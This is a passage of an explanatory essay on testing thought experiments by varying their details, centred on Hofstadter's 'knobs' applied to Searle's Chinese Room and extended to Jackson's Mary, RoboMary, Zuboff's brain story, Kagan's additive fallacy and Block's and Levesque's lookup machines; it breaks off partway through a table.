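# Turning the knobs: how to test a thought experiment by changing its details

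## The Chinese Room and Hofstadter's five knobs

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test or support a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, people use them in economics, history, mathematics and physics as well as in philosophy, and mostly share them as stories. In philosophy, the story usually ends with a question, and the answer is an intuition, a judgment that comes to mind before any argument for it. An intuition can depend on the feature of the case that the claim is about or on something incidental, such as how large or slow the imagined things are, and the person who has it often cannot tell which.

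One way to test a thought experiment is to change its details and see whether the intuition changes with them. Buzzoni (2018), in *Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach on Thought Experiments*, explains that the physicist Ernst Mach had already identified this "method of variation" in both laboratory and thought experiments. Experimenters vary natural circumstances in the laboratory and ideas of those circumstances in a thought experiment. In 1981 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the method by treating a thought experiment as a device with knobs. A knob is a detail of the case that could have been different, and its setting is the value it has in one version. Hofstadter developed this approach using a single example, the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything.

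The same argument gave rise to the term "intuition pump". The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1980) coined it in *The milk of human intentionality*, a short reply to Searle, for a thought experiment that persuades mainly by producing a strong intuition. He described it as a device that provokes a family of intuitions through variations on one basic case, typically to persuade or teach people and seldom to discover anything. In *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett (1996) admitted that this first use was derogatory. He did not object to intuition pumps, among which he counted Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature, but he insisted that they are stories and should not be mistaken for sound arguments. In the 1980 definition, the persuader varies the case until the listener gives in, whereas Hofstadter had the listener vary it.

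### The room and the systems reply

Searle argued against a thesis he called strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how humans understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story, because Schank's group had supplied it with general information about restaurants.

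Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, imagines that someone has locked him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating its symbols with those of the first, and a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the rules "the program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that no outsider can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look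 equally good from outside, but he understands only the English.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than it is often taken to be. He argues in the paper's abstract that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality, the feature that makes a mental state be about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. The room is a counterexample because the person in it runs the program without understanding Chinese. The argument does not rule out thinking machines. Searle counts the brain as a machine, and he leaves it to empirical research whether some other chemistry could have the same "causal powers" to produce a mind. He is even more cautious about the second part of strong AI, the claim that a program explains human understanding. He finds this claim incredible but admits that he has not shown it to be false. Searle later recast his conclusion in terms of consciousness.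 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the 1980 argument does not directly support this change.

Searle tried the example on people working in artificial intelligence and collected their replies. The systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, matters most here. According to this reply, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper and stores of symbols, and the whole system does understand.

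Searle answers by putting the whole system inside the man, who memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, outdoors if he likes. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system cannot understand it either. He adds two objections. The only ground for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. And if turning inputs into outputs were enough, a stomach would understand too. He also admits that he can hardly take the reply seriously, because he does not see how a person who does not understand Chinese could form a thing that does by being combined with some "bits of paper", a phrase that later caused a good deal of trouble.

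### Five knobs and a point of view

Hofstadter answered Searle in a commentary that accompanied the reprint of Searle's paper in *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), an anthology on the self and the mind. He defends the systems reply, and his first complaint is about scale. Searle starts with a program like Schank's, which answers limited questions about a few subjects. Working through even that by hand would take days, perhaps months, of appalling boredom. Searle then moves, without saying so, to a program that passes the Turing test, meaning that a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human being. Such a program would have to embody something like an entire human mind. Hofstadter supposes that it would fill millions of pages, if not billions, and he asks how anyone who struggles to memorise a paragraph could memorise all of that.

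Hofstadter's complaint is fair but not enough by itself, because thought experiments may ask for things no one could do. Searle later replied in The New York Review of Books that the limits of human memory are real but irrelevant. Hofstadter has to show that the unrealistic parts of the story affect the intuition, and he uses the knobs to do this.

He treats the room as one member of a large family of imagined simulations of a human mind, each of which corresponds to one choice of settings. He counts about five knobs and allows that someone else might find more:

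- Material, the stuff of which the simulation consists: neurons and chemicals, water pipes, paper with symbols on it, toilet paper and stones, or the data structures of a computer.
- Level of detail, or how finely the simulation copies the brain. It can go down to particles inside atoms, stop at cells and synapses, or deal only in concepts and ideas.
- Physical size. Hofstadter assumes that a network of water pipes could shrink to fit in a thimble and that a chemical process could grow to any scale.
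- The size and nature of the demon, his name for whoever or whatever carries out the steps. It may be a person, an elf small enough to sit inside a neuron, or something that is not alive at all.
- Speed, from millions of operations in a microsecond to one every few seconds.

Searle had turned two of these knobs himself. Some of his critics proposed a program that would copy the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied with a man who opens and shuts valves on an enormous set of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. That version changes both the material and the level of detail, and Searle still judged that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, which counts in his favour. But he never varied the demon, who is an ordinary human being working at a human pace in the room, in the waterworks and in a third version where the man sits inside a robot.

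Besides the five knobs, Hofstadter lists a choice of point of view. Suppose that the simulated Chinese speaker is a woman and the demon is a man. Both can report on whether they understand. The man says in English that he doesn't, while the woman may well say in Chinese that she does, and the reader must decide whom to believe. Unlike the knobs, which change what the case contains or how fast it runs, this choice leaves the events the same and affects only whose report counts.

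But the knobs do make one viewpoint easier to adopt than the other. Searle's demon is about our size, speaks our language and works at roughly our speed. The woman's answers come perhaps once a century, in a script that most readers of the paper cannot read. Hofstadter suggests that this is why readers side with the man. If he is right, they are swayed by settings that have no obvious bearing on whether anyone in the story understands Chinese.

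### Haugeland's demon

To test this, Hofstadter borrows a case from the philosopher John Haugeland, one of the original commentators on Searle's paper. A woman's neurons can no longer release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one neuron to the next. But a tiny demon lives in her head. Whenever a neuron would have released its transmitters, the demon tickles the right synapse of the next neuron, with exactly the effect the chemicals would have had. He moves between synapses in trillionths of a second and never falls behind, so her brain runs just as it would if she were healthy. Does she still think?

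Searle agreed that she does. Hofstadter objects that this is inconsistent. In the Chinese Room, Searle told everyone to listen to the demon and ignore the woman, but here he does the reverse, even though the demon could protest that he controls everything she does. Yet the two cases match part for part. The synapses correspond to the bits of paper, the layout of her brain to the program, and tickling a synapse to writing down a squiggle.

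Hofstadter then turns some of the knobs back. He enlarges the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, so that the demon can be as big as a person, and lets the demon work at a reasonable human speed. He doesn't guess whom Searle should listen to now, and says only that anyone who found the systems reply compelling for the small brain should find it compelling for the large one.

| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's variant | The Earth-sized brain |
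|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | Firing of neurons | Firing of neurons |
| Physical size | A room | A brain | The Earth |
| Demon | Human-sized | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Dazzlingly fast | A human pace |

Searle's reason for his verdict on Haugeland's case was that the woman's neurons still have the right causal powers and merely need some help from the demon. He repeated it in 1982 in The New York Review of Books, saying that if the demon fully restores the powers of her brain, she obviously understands. He argued that this concedes nothing to the systems reply, because its defenders believe that a system made of any substance could have a mind, and this one is made of brain tissue.

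This answers the charge that Searle is inconsistent and listens to whichever party suits him. He applies one test, whether the causal powers of a brain are present, and in his view neurons pass it and paper fails. By the same test, the woman with the Earth-sized brain understands if her gigantic neurons keep the causal powers of small ones, regardless of the pace or the size of the demon.

But this answer weakens Searle's argument. In the room, the man's ignorance was the evidence that nobody understood Chinese. Haugeland's demon can be just as ignorant, yet Searle sets its ignorance aside. So the ignorance of whoever carries out the steps cannot be enough to show that understanding is absent. One also needs a view about which materials can produce a mind, and a reader who does not already share Searle's view will not get it from the room. Searle can point out one real difference, that the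 man who memorises the rules contains the entire system, while Haugeland's demon does not contain the woman. But then his argument depends heavily on the memorising, which Hofstadter thinks no one can properly imagine.

Hofstadter's use of the case also has a weakness. Haugeland's variant moves all five knobs at once, as the table shows, so we can't tell which one changed Searle's verdict. Searle attributes the change to the material, while Hofstadter suspects size and speed. The Earth-sized brain is a better test because it keeps Haugeland's material and level of detail and changes only the scale and pace. If a reader believed the woman understood when her brain was in her skull, but doubts it as the brain grows to the size of a planet, then scale was affecting the intuition. If the reader's judgment stays the same, that is some reason to side with Searle about the material. Hofstadter does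 not report which of these happens to people, and his original use of the method in 1981 was much looser than the image of a control panel suggests.

### "A few slips" and "bits of paper"

In April 1982 Searle reviewed *The Mind's I* for The New York Review of Books and accused its editors of fabricating a quotation. He had written "bits of paper", but the commentary quoted him as writing "a few slips of paper". The commentary repeated the phrase five times and cited it as proof that he failed to see how large the program would be. He noted that the initials under the commentary indicated Hofstadter had written it. He thought it worse that the false phrase reversed his meaning, since his own statement of the systems reply made clear that the program would take up a great many bits of paper.

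Dennett answered in The New York Review of Books that June. He wrote that the misquotation was an accident, apologised, and said the next printing would correct it. But he said the argument needed no other change, because "bits of paper" makes the system sound just as trivial. He proposed replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its staff, and asked whether it was still so absurd that the whole, including the person, might have powers that none of its parts has.

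The Library of Congress stands for the amount of program, a knob missing from Hofstadter's list. His third knob sets physical size, and he was happy to imagine the whole apparatus inside a thimble, but shrinking the apparatus doesn't change the amount of program.

Dennett made a similar change to a verb. He had once said that he understands English and his brain does not, and Searle had replied that one might as well say, "I digest pizza; my stomach doesn't." Dennett suggested that this reply fails if we change "digest" to "enjoy", because the whole person, rather than any part, enjoys the pizza.

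Searle replied that he was asking how the system could attach any meaning to the Chinese symbols. His argument did not depend on the system's size or on whether a whole can have properties its parts lack. The man, he argued, has only syntax (rules for handling shapes) and no semantics (a grasp of what the shapes mean). The same is true of the system, even if it is as big as the Library of Congress.

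Dennett's image of a larger library makes the systems reply sound less silly, but it doesn't answer the good question of where the meanings would come from. Still, Searle's reply changes the role of the story. If no amount of rule-following can add up to meaning, then the room merely illustrates that principle, and turning the knobs would make no difference. The principle would then need its own defence. If the room is supposed to be that defence, then it matters a great deal whether people find the conclusion obvious because they are picturing a man with a small heap of paper.

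Three decades later, Dennett joked in a footnote that if so slight a change of wording could transform Searle's argument, that in a way proved the critics' point, since people whose intuitions are being pumped should know that a single word can change their response. This is a little unfair to Searle, who had complained that the phrase misrepresented what he had in mind and never granted that size made any difference to his conclusion.

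### Turning all the knobs

That footnote comes from Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), which turns Hofstadter's device into a general rule. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on Dennett's method, quotes the central passages. Dennett now says he loves intuition pumps, and considers some excellent, some dubious and only a few downright deceptive. To sort them, he advises readers to treat each pump as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs" to see whether it still produces the same intuition. An intuition is robust if it stays the same when someone changes details that should not matter.

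A changed intuition does not show which version of the story to trust. *The Mind's I* advises readers to work out which features of the narrative produce the intuition, and *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes this advice. Every story has to leave things out, which is harmless when the omitted details are irrelevant. But when the omissions themselves produce the intuition, the reader should mistrust the conclusion. Dennett and Hofstadter called this a matter of "delicate judgment", and their long dispute with Searle supports that description.

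When Dennett applies the rule to the Chinese Room in 2013, he turns another knob, the level at which one describes the program. It is easy to confuse with Hofstadter's level-of-detail knob, which replaces one program with another, such as one that copies neurons with one that handles concepts. Dennett keeps the program fixed and redescribes it, so his knob is more like Hofstadter's point-of-view knob. At the lowest level, a man matches shapes with shapes, and comprehension is nowhere to be found. At a higher level, the same activity includes whatever it takes to hold a conversation in Chinese, such as keeping track of what the other speaker has said and working out a sensible answer. Dennett argues that under this description the system's comprehension is no longer unimaginable, and the systems reply, which had sounded embarrassing, "looks obviously correct".

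Searle would presumably say that redescribing the symbols adds no meaning to them, and Dennett's official conclusion is more modest than that phrase suggests. He claims that the room was supposed to show that strong AI is impossible, and that it fails to do so. He does not infer that the programs of Searle's day understood anything, or that better versions of them would have. The failure of Searle's argument leaves open whether any machine does understand.

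## How to vary a thought experiment and read the result

"Turn all the knobs" is only advice. Anyone who follows it soon has to decide which knobs count, how to turn them and what to conclude when the intuition changes. Five steps turn it into a procedure:

1. Write down the conclusion, its strength (that something is impossible, possible or likely) and the intuition offered for it.
2. List the details and sort them into stipulations, details the author treats as irrelevant, and details the story leaves unsaid. A stipulation is a detail the argument needs, so that changing it changes the question.
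3. Change one detail, retell the case in full, and record your judgment before going on.
4. Turn the knobs that threaten your own view as well as those that threaten your opponent's.
5. Read the result, which depends on whether the detail should have mattered.

### Practising on Mary

The philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist, is a good practice case because his critics have retold it with so many changes. Alter sets out the original in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has never had a colour experience. From lectures on a black-and-white television, she learns everything a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology could teach her about seeing in colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a red rose. Intuitively, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the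 view that everything is physical, is false.

Jackson reaches that conclusion in two steps. He goes from the intuition to the premise that nobody could deduce what seeing red is like from the complete physical truth "a priori", by reason alone. From that premise he concludes that physicalism is false. Because the premise is that the deduction is impossible, a single Mary who managed it would refute the premise, while a Mary who found out about red in some other way would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in the argument. The intuition that Mary learns something is only one of them, and another is that she gains information rather than an ability. Testing the intuition by varying the story's details won't settle whether she gains information or an ability.

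We stipulate that Mary knows all the physical facts and has never experienced colour. The rose is irrelevant, since a tomato would do. The trouble comes from a detail the story omits, which is what it would be like to know all the physical facts. Kiymaz (2020), in *A Priori Physicalism and the Knowledge Argument*, describes physicalists who think the intuition that Mary would make a discovery is powerful only because we have so little grasp of what such knowledge would be like. They think that simply assuming she would make one begs the question, because it takes for granted what the argument has to prove. Kiymaz defends the argument against them. Still, it is easy to picture Mary as merely a very well-read scientist, much as it is easy to picture Searle's program as a small heap of paper.

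A story can depend on a detail it never states. In *The Story of a Brain*, chapter 12 of *The Mind's I*, Zuboff (1981) imagines scientists who keep a man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate its neurons to give him pleasant experiences. When a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists fit each half with a "cartridge" that supplies the impulses the other half would have sent, because they believe that only the pattern of firing matters. The halves then no longer need to be close together, affect each other or even run at the same time. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath, and someone realises that one neuron of each type, firing once, ought to be enough for every possible experience.

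In their commentary on the story, Hofstadter and Dennett point out that Zuboff says very little about the cartridges, which sound like mere beepers. Suppose a strike closed every television station and a company offered cartridges that would play ten channels of realistic television instead. Someone would first have to make all those programmes. Zuboff's cartridges would likewise have to contain everything the rest of the brain would have contributed, worked out in advance. A reader who fills in this detail will find the first cartridge much harder to accept as a harmless step, though the editors claim to have struck only "glancing blows".

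Zuboff's scientists also make a mistake that the third step should prevent. They compare the divided brain with an ordinary one in a head only by its pattern of firing, which their theory already treats as all that matters. When a colleague asks whether the man is still having the experience, they dismiss the question, and a series of harmless-looking changes leads them to a conclusion few people would accept in one step. It helps to return to the original after every change and judge both cases again. It also helps to retell the whole case, because a listener who hears only "now imagine it faster" will keep the old picture.

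Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test a definition used in technology design, under which anyone who uses a system or is affected by it is a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value. Their imagined system predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and they change only the person being classified. A judge who uses the predictions counts as a stakeholder, as one would expect. The owner of a for-profit prison, who earns more if the system predicts too much reoffending, also counts, but most people would object to including the owner. Since nothing else has changed, the objection must come from the owner's role.

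For the fourth step, anyone who likes Jackson's argument can try a variant discussed in Howell's *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity* (2007). Mary is now an "ectoplasmologist" who knows everything about a nonmaterial substance that underlies vision. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so by the same reasoning dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, must be inadequate too. Howell replies that this misses the point, because what physicalism leaves out is not another kind of stuff. If he is right, the intuition is still reasonable, but it doesn't favor a nonmaterial substance over matter.

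### What each result licenses

If the intuition survives a change in an irrelevant detail, that detail is probably not producing it, at least while the other details stay the same. Dennett asks how much a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" must know about doctors to believe it. Most people will feel that understanding comes in degrees, and this intuition survives a great many changes. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* notes that it stays just as clear with a different job, or with an adult who still has something to learn about the subject. It is reasonable to rely on such an intuition, though people can also share a mistake that persists however the details change. If an intuition survives even a change that should have made a difference, as it does in the ectoplasm case for anyone who rejects Howell's reply, it is probably not a response to the feature the argument is about.

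If changing a detail that should not matter reverses the intuition, the argument loses its support, although its conclusion may still be true. The reader must then decide which version to trust. Suppose a reader denies understanding to a slow system but grants it to a fast one. Slowness may have hidden the understanding, or speed may have created an illusion of it. The reader needs a reason other than the two intuitions to choose between these explanations. *The Mind's I* advises finding the features of the narrative that produce the intuition, which is useful here. The reader can fill in what each version leaves out and see which judgment changes.

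If an argument is good, changing a detail that should matter should flip the verdict. If Mary had seen plenty of red things before she entered the room, nobody would expect her to learn what red is like on leaving it. This flip counts slightly in Jackson's favour, and it can't count against him, because the new case is about a different question. Ajmani and colleagues give an extreme example, "Searle's Pi Room", in which the person receives a number n and looks up the nth digit of pi in a book. There is no understanding of pi for this person to lack, so nothing follows about strong AI.

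Sometimes people can produce opposite intuitions that are each robust. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* gives Dennett's dispute over philosophical zombies (beings physically just like people but with no conscious experience) as an example. Neither story can settle such a dispute, so Dennett asks whether either intuition explains or predicts anything. He grants that the philosopher David Chalmers has "one potent intuition" for a special "Hard Problem" of consciousness, but calls it "theoretically inert". The essay also suggests comparing how much of the range of settings each intuition holds across. This comparison is of limited help because the result depends on which knobs one lists and how finely one divides them.

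### RoboMary

People can disagree about whether a change has altered the question. Dennett's RoboMary is a robot with all of Mary's physical knowledge. In the version he emphasises, her colour system is locked so that it registers only shades of grey. When she looks at a ripe tomato, she goes into a complicated internal state, A. She has also built a model of herself from the outside, as she would of any other being, and she uses it to work out state B, the one she would have gone into with her colour system unlocked. She then adjusts everything that differs between A and B, which puts her into B. State B is the state that an experience of red normally causes, not the experience itself. Dennett says that she now knows what it is like for her to see a red tomato, and he sees no reason why Mary couldn't do the same.

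Alter objects that RoboMary hasn't deduced what red is like. He compares two ways to learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. One is to prove it from Euclid's axioms. The other is to use a future neuroscientist's device, which puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer but works only if you contemplate the axioms for a few seconds. Both methods involve the axioms, but only the proof is a deduction. RoboMary's method is like the device, because she worked out which state to enter and then gained the knowledge by entering it.

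Dennett saw this objection in draft and answered that it rests on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of enlightening oneself. Alter rightly replies that the premise Dennett set out to challenge is specifically about deduction. RoboMary does weaken the cruder idea that nobody can know what red is like without having seen it, but Alter doesn't need that idea. He even accepts that "Swamp Mary" knows what red is like because lightning happened to put her brain into the state that seeing a rose would have produced.

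RoboMary is still useful because she makes the disagreement easier to locate. She has a complete description of B before she enters it. If she can tell from the description what seeing red is like, she has no need to enter B, and if she can't, she is as ignorant as Mary was. Dennett has moved the disputed step from Mary leaving her room to RoboMary adjusting herself. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005) traces the dispute further back, to whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

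### How strange a case may be

Dennett's rule of thumb is that the further a thought experiment departs from reality, the less useful it is. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes two of the cases he dismisses. In one, a cow gives birth to something that is atom for atom like a shark. In the other, a demon turns water solid at room temperature by smiling at it, and someone asks whether the result is ice. Some philosophers reply that such cases are logically possible, which is enough even if the laws of nature rule them out, and they point out that Galileo ignored friction.

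How good this reply is depends on how strong the conclusion is. One coherent counterexample, however outlandish, refutes a claim that a connection holds necessarily. Alter treats physicalism as such a claim, because it requires the physical truths to necessitate all the others. But a case that breaks the laws of nature is irrelevant to a claim about what brains or computers are likely to do. Ajmani and colleagues agree with Mach that a thought experiment doesn't have to be possible to carry out. They require only that it be "tractable", meaning that it properly tests the proposition without making the answer trivial.

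But the comparison with Galileo does little to support the smiling demon. As a surface gets smoother, the result approaches the frictionless one, but no series of ordinary freezings leads to the demon's smile. Dennett's rule is probably most useful after a flip, when it gives a reason to put more weight on the judgment about the more ordinary case, because people form their intuitions on ordinary cases. Applied strictly, the rule would also count against RoboMary and Haugeland's demon.

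### When one knob depends on another

Changing one detail at a time can mislead when details interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on another. The standard example comes from the philosopher James Rachels, who wanted to show that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

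Shelly Kagan's 1988 paper *The additive fallacy* is named after the mistake he saw in such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan argues that Rachels assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every matched pair of cases. This assumption rests on treating an act's moral status as a sum to which each factor contributes separately. But someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse. By Rachels's reasoning, killing would then be both worse and not worse than letting die. Kagan also asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, a factor can make a large difference in one case and none in another where some other factor is zero.

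Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses an example inspired by Kant, on whose view it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and for a vicious person to be unhappy. With values made up for illustration:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Vicious | −6 | −2 | −4 |

Someone who varied happiness only among the virtuous would conclude that happiness always improves things. Brown thinks "Naive Additive Fallacy" would be a better name for this mistake. If the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X", which is just X, would be worth twice as much as X, so everything would have to be worth zero. Addition that counts overlapping parts only once is consistent with Kant's view. The practical lesson for varying a thought experiment is the same under either name.

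An interaction between details can also hide the source of an intuition. A reader might deny understanding to any system that is slow and to any system made of paper. This reader would still deny that Searle's room understands if we only sped it up, because it would still be made of paper, or if we only replaced the paper with neurons, because it would still be slow. Both details would therefore seem irrelevant when changed separately, and we would have to change them together to discover that they matter.

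Five knobs with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 cases. The original and the five single changes cover 6 of them, leaving 26. Trying every pair of changes covers 10 more. Few people will sit through 32 versions of a story. A shorter check repeats the single changes from the opposite starting point, with all five knobs on their other setting, for a total of 12 cases. If a knob has different effects from the two starting points, it must interact with at least one other knob. Even if its effect is the same from both, it may still interact with others in cases that weren't tested.

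The count of 32 covers only the five knobs on the list. Dennett's Library of Congress added a sixth, the amount of program, which would double the number to 64. *Creativity as Variations on a Theme* (Agarwal, 2023) summarises a 1982 column in which Hofstadter pictured a concept as a box with knobs. He concluded that there are infinitely many knobs, and that which ones a person notices depends on what else they have in mind. Nobody can turn them all, so anyone who calls an intuition robust should say which changes they tried. Asking someone with a different background can help find other changes to try.

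### Do intuitions stay put?

Intuitions can also shift for reasons outside the story, such as which case a person heard just before. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) with 324 professional philosophers and larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants judged moral cases in different orders. One was the trolley problem, where one can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. Order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways to describe it, but the order effects were no smaller.

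This raises doubts about the method, because it suggests that thinking about variants isn't enough to protect anyone. But a short delay with encouragement to reflect involves much less than writing down judgments on fully retold cases. With a written record, two people can at least go through the same versions in opposite orders and compare their answers.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Joshua Knobe argues from the experimental literature that intuitions vary less than many philosophers had supposed. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, are more doubtful, citing the philosopher Edouard Machery for the view that speakers of a language probably share no universal set of intuitions. Testing a thought experiment by changing its details is compatible with either view. The stability Knobe describes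 is across people and circumstances, so details inside the story can still change the verdict. If Knobe is right, a changed verdict is more informative, because we can more safely attribute it to the changed detail.

### Who decides what should matter?

Interpreting a result requires a view about which details should matter, and Dennett's critics say he begs the question here. Williams and Barwich discuss his attack on qualia, the private felt qualities that experiences seem to have. Dennett argued that when someone's reports of an experience change, an account with qualia and an account without them can fit the same data. He took this as a reason to prefer the account without them. His opponents found this reasoning shallow at best and circular at worst.

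Williams and Barwich defend Dennett with W. V. Quine's idea that inquiry always starts within an inherited picture of the world and improves it from inside. If two accounts fit the data equally well, Dennett may prefer the one that also fits evolutionary theory and physicalism. On their reading, he keeps intuitions but lets science revise them. In the middle of *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, he teaches readers to program a very simple computer and has them practise for a few hours. He hopes to improve their intuitions about what simple, uncomprehending parts can do, which in effect changes how they judge a thought experiment without changing its details.

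This is a fair answer to the charge that Dennett has no reason for his preference. It won't convince someone who doubts physicalism, since physicalism is one of his background assumptions. People who respect the science also sometimes disagree about how to interpret it. The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who share Dennett's respect for it, accused him of letting his engineering intuitions distort the evidence on how the brain handles the eye's blind spot. Williams and Barwich side with Dennett in that dispute but accept that such assumptions always shape how people read the data.

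The same difficulty affects the second step of the procedure. A defender of the systems reply will list the material of the Chinese Room as irrelevant, while Searle will list it as a stipulation. If the intuition flips when neurons replace paper, each will take that as support for their side. They need to argue about how to classify the detail before either of them changes it.

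## Testing arguments about machine minds

Philosophers and computer scientists have given reasons why three details of the Chinese Room do or do not matter: the speed of the system, the size and organisation of its rulebook, and the material the system is made of.

### Speed

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) argues that speed matters because an intelligent creature has to keep up with its surroundings. He compares two machines that run the same program. One consists of beer cans tied together with string and runs about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the real world, and he is willing to call it, but not the slow one, "literally a mind". He doesn't think that some critical speed produces a mind, because the beer cans would do just as well if the outside world slowed down by the same factor.

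*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) applies a similar thought to the Chinese Room, pointing out that a room that answers much too slowly or much too quickly would no longer pass for a Chinese speaker. This is true if the people outside are ordinary, but Searle can stipulate that they are patient enough to wait, or that they live as slowly as the room works. By Dennett's own standard, the room would then have lost nothing.

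Paul and Patricia Churchland's luminous room illustrates a different mistake, inferring that something is absent because nobody can detect it. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that moving forces around can't amount to light. The critic is wrong because the waves are there, but they are too long and too weak for human eyes to see. Visible light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second, while a hand can wave a magnet only a few times a second.

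The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese. They object to his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which they think already supplies 90 percent of his conclusion. A room that seems to contain no understanding doesn't establish that premise, any more than the dark room refutes Maxwell's theory of light.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replies that the two cases are not analogous. Physics explains light causally, from the bottom up. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no physical powers and can only bring about the next step of the program. He adds that symbols have no meaning of their own. The man in the room might decide out of boredom that they stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. A defender of strong AI might appeal instead to the physical powers of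 the hardware. Searle accepts that hardware might in principle produce consciousness, but argues that the program would then not be what produces it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a program is enough for a mind regardless of what runs it. It works less well against Dennett, who says that a program sitting on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2, and that only a program running on a suitably fast machine could give something a mind. The chess example is also weaker than it looks. One can invent a code that turns a long Chinese conversation into a legal chess game, but it would have to be very contrived, and Searle doesn't say why that reading should count for as much as the Chinese one.

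The Churchlands' luminous room analogy also has a weakness, because waving a magnet faster changes the wavelength of what it emits, while running a program faster doesn't change its steps. The analogy shows that a slow process may have a property nobody notices, but it gives no reason to expect understanding to appear as the Chinese room speeds up.

### The size and organisation of the rulebook

Searle holds that the size of the system is irrelevant. Even if he is right, a rulebook that stores every answer differs from one that works answers out, and the first would be enormously larger.

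The philosopher Ned Block described the first kind of system in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His machine stores a reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but it only looks up its replies, and most people judge that it has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows this.

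No one could build Block's machine. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block had already answered this objection by saying that the machine need only be logically possible. That is enough to attack a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, as he was doing, but not to show what a system that really holds a conversation would have inside it.

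In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque takes up that question with a simpler room. A person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section within it for every second number, and so on through the twentieth, where the person finds the sum and copies it out. The person is not adding, but Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it can't exist.

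Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for using it. The person works through the rightmost digits of the twenty numbers one at a time, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and repeats. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, since schools teach addition in much the same way. He then looks for something in between:

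| What the book stores | How the person uses it | Is the person adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰⁰ sums of twenty numbers (Book A) | Looks up the answer in one step | No |
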